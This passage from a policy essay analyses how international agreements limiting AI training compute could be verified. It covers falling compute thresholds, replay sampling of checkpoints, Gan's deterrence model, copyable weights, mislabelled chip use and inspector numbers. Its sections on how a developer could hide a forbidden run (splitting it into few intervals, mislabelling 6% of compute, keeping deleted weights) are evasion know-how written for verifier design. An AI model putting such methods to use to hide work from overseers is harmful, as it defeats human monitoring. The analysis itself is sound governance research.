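The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is based on physics, because too small an amount cannot sustain a chain reaction. Cochran disputes the figure, but the physics does not change. The compute needed to give an AI model a particular ability, however, falls every year as developers find better methods, and nobody knows of a lower limit.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The paper combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which family is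 used, ranging from no fall to fiftyfold a year. A version that followed the most efficient models gave ninefold.

The following table applies these rates to a limit of 10^26 FLOP over two years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same ability after two years (FLOP) | Chips for a hidden 90-day run | Replays needed in a permitted run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | 296 |
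| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 6,316 |
| Ninefold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 7,764 |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | 13 | 9,500 |

The last column applies the sampling formula to the earlier example of a 10,000-interval run in which 10^24 hidden FLOP counted as serious. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, 2.8 × 10^22 hidden FLOP would be just as serious. A developer could fit that into three intervals instead of 100, so the verifier would have to replay 63% of the run instead of 3%.

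Judging by Anthropic's own figures, a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP already appears too high. Alongside Kaplan's article on pacing, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI law, SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most of them.

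*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He pointed out that the disclosure covers most but not all of the year's models, and guessed that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods. If he is right, the limit still works for the strongest models, but only until the methods improve again.

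One remedy is to keep lowering the limit, as Baker recommended in 2023. This would keep the number of replays per run low, because a verifier can divide a small run into 10,000 intervals as easily as a large one. But more runs would exceed the limit, and a hidden run would need fewer chips. If the limit fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about two and a half years, and to 10^22 in about five. On the assumptions used earlier, a single server with eight chips could finish a run of 10^22 in 36 days, and inspectors could not visit every office that has such a server.

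If the parties keep allowing large runs, they can instead shorten the intervals. With 360,000 intervals in the 10^26 FLOP run, the verifier would again need to replay only 3% of the computation. But for a model with a trillion weights, storing two copies of every checkpoint would cost about $300 million, compared with $8.4 million for 10,000 intervals. Recomputing some checkpoints instead of storing them would reduce the cost, but two more years of progress would require another 36-fold increase in the number of intervals.

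A limit on pretraining loss would not drift in this way, because loss measures the model rather than the work that went into it. The verifier could test the loss of a declared checkpoint in the sealed environment. But the limit would still not cover reinforcement learning, and a secret run has no declared checkpoint to test. The parties would therefore also need a compute limit, at least to know how large a data centre to look for.

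### A product that anyone can copy

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch missiles being cut up or burned, which destroyed them permanently. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable disk, so its developer can delete it in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy. Although an agreement can stop countries from training new models, it therefore can't make them give up existing ones the way START I made them give up missiles.

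The verifier therefore has to discover a violation before the run ends. This is difficult even with sampling during the run, because investigations take time. Suppose a forbidden run lasts 90 days and the parties adopt the deadlines suggested earlier: one day for a second replay, ten for the developer's explanation and 30 for further replays. These steps take 41 days, so the first failed replay must come by day 49 for the investigation to finish before the run does. If the verifier spreads 296 replays evenly over the run and 100 of the 10,000 intervals are false, the chance of a failed replay by then is about 80%. A ten-day pause in training would raise the chance of finishing in time to about 86%. Even then, the developer would keep its latest checkpoint, which might be nearly as capable as the finished model.

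Defenders of inspection can answer that a model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it. Using it to do the work of thousands of researchers would take a large data centre, which inspectors could monitor. This is a good answer for violations whose benefit comes from large-scale use, but a poor one for cyberattacks, since a few hundred chips are enough to serve a large model.

Copying also spreads abilities without theft. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. An agreement that covers only some developers may therefore only delay an ability by months.

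### A shrinking time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to respond to a violation changes while an agreement is in force. In the model, two countries agree to stop improving their most advanced AI for 36 months. One, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work on the first day, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. It catches up after 12 months, twice its original lag, because it has less to absorb as it gets closer.

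Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

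Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter the follower. Each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that races while the other waits receives 3.2. If monitoring would uncover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that it does so within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheater caught in time ends up in a race and receives 1.0, so cheating does not pay if

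2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which means a 32% chance of detection within the window. But monitoring reduces each country's benefit by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The rate *m* therefore cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556, and the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would take more from each country than it gains from the agreement.

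The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The agreement also commits both sides to equal safety research | 25.5 |

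Gan calls these inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result also depends on the assumption that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In the example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan's baseline payoffs are also based on milder dangers than the scenario's. Under the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable, and the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

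The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The mechanism is more credible than the number, because it requires only that chips accumulate while models stay the same. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If installed compute grew at that pace, the window would still shrink, though more slowly than in Gan's example.

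In this model, the parties would have to check more as time passes unless they froze new chips, which would also restrict the commercial services that run on them. The detection rate that Gan's example requires more than doubles over the first two years, so an audit rate fixed at the start would gradually stop deterring violations. The agreement would also end several months earlier if the leader waited for the 41-day investigation before starting to respond.

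### Parity and a lasting lead

START I and New START set the same limits for both countries, so neither had to accept permanent inferiority. Each had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. An advantage in AI may grow by itself if the best models help build their successors, so a small violation could bring a lasting lead. The leading country would also have a reason to refuse equal limits, and the trailing country a reason to refuse a freeze.

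Unequal agreements can last. The NPT, which lets only five members have nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970. But most of the states that agreed not to acquire them were not competing with the United States or the Soviet Union for first place, so the treaty is a better precedent for bringing smaller countries into an AI agreement than for limiting the two leaders.

Gan's model suggests that parity has mixed effects. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either side would pay in the main example. Equal expectations about the outcome of a race help. If the leader expects to end up with 60% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less by keeping the pause, and the last workable month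 falls from 18.9 to 2.9. The most favourable case would be two countries that expect to do equally well in a race but would need a long time to overtake each other, but governments can't choose to be in that position.

Nobody outside the two governments knows how large the gap between American and Chinese AI is. The open-weight model in Epoch AI's comparison, GLM-5.3, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, so published Chinese models were probably no more than about seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. That lead does not look insurmountable, but it is weak evidence about unreleased models or how fast China could catch up during a pause.

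### The same chips for permitted and forbidden work

Inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to check that it did not hold a banned SS-20. A forbidden training run can use the same chips and the same code as a permitted one and differ only in its length or its data. An inspector cannot tell the two apart from power readings, camera footage or a walk through the data centre.

Much of the world's AI hardware also belongs to organisations that aren't competing to build the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. An agreement limited to those five would leave more than enough chips elsewhere for a forbidden training run.

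The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by counting tonnes, and an AI agreement could count FLOP, whatever their purpose. That would work for limiting the size of runs, but not for slowing research on more capable models while letting companies serve their customers and study safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user, the model and the type of work, and publish the totals. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

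A 6% error may be acceptable for measuring how a company divides its effort, but it is too large for ruling out a single forbidden run. If a company with a million chips could mislabel 6% of its work, it could hide the work of 60,000 chips, which is more than the 32,000 needed for the hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example. The verifier would therefore need replay and limits on run size as well as the labels.

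### The supply of inspectors

All these problems mean that more inspectors are needed. In 2023, Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided the rules covered only compute-intensive development in data centres.

That conclusion depends on where the threshold is. At a company with a million recent chips, Shavit's method needed about 1,900 chip inspections a year to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, enough work for two inspectors. If training became six times more efficient each year, catching an equally capable run two years later would take about 69,000 inspections a year, or 69 inspectors. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. If the company's own computing power also grew that fast over those two years, checking it would take about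 430 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had for the whole world in 2021.

Machines could do much of this work. Chips could report their own logs, and a sealed environment can replay intervals of training without anyone watching. People would still have to check that the equipment was genuine, read code after a failed replay and judge the developer's explanations. AI companies most want to hire the people who can do this, and a foreign government would not accept inspectors lent by a rival company. Training such a group takes years, so Panda and McKeon sensibly urge governments to assemble technical advisers before there is a treaty to negotiate.

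### What is easier to check in a training run

If the software is exactly repeatable and the records are complete, a verifier can repeat part of a training run years later and compare every digit of the result. The verifier can also apply new tests to old runs, as long as the developer still has the files. An inspector who doubts a factory's account of a missile cannot have the same missile built again, and nobody at Tokai could remeasure plutonium that had already passed through the plant. The correctness of a training declaration, though not its completeness, is therefore easier to check than that of a declaration under any of the older treaties.

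Fixing a declaration at a point in time is also much easier than it was at Westinghouse or at a missile base, because nothing has to be kept in place. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of 10,000 checkpoints would take up about a tenth as much space as an ordinary photograph.

Advanced chips come from fewer places than uranium does. A handful of companies design most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the majority, so a register that began at the factory would have few places to cover. Fast growth would also help, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, a register that recorded only new chips would cover about 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84% after two, even if no old chips were retired. This concentration of production may not last, because China is building up its own chip industry. If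 it ends, the register would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, or a way to estimate their output from outside.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Baker's optimism about AI verification is based on comparing its obstacles, namely secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents, with those to nuclear verification. Governments may hesitate to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker acknowledged that states would probably accept only less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI's dangers a lower priority, but thought this might change.

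Critics of the nuclear analogy were more vocal by 2026. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In a podcast discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) contend that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. However, Panda and McKeon call the analogy troubled but consider verification one of the areas where it still offers useful guidance.

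The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Baker asked whether verification would be feasible if governments wanted an agreement, and set aside other reasons negotiations might fail. LaRoche and Panda are more concerned with those reasons. Baker's case is strongest on secrecy and precedents, where there are close parallels in nuclear history. It is weaker on cost, because the scope his estimate assumed would keep widening as compute requirements fell. He did not include copying or a shrinking response time among the obstacles he compared, and nuclear history is much less useful for those.

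The argument for starting with domestic rules is partly practical. A government that cannot make its own developers keep training records has nothing to show a foreign inspector, and company logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose would be useful even without a treaty. But domestic rules do not have to come first. The United States passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after the convention took effect, and American chemical companies had to open their plants to international inspectors because of the treaty.
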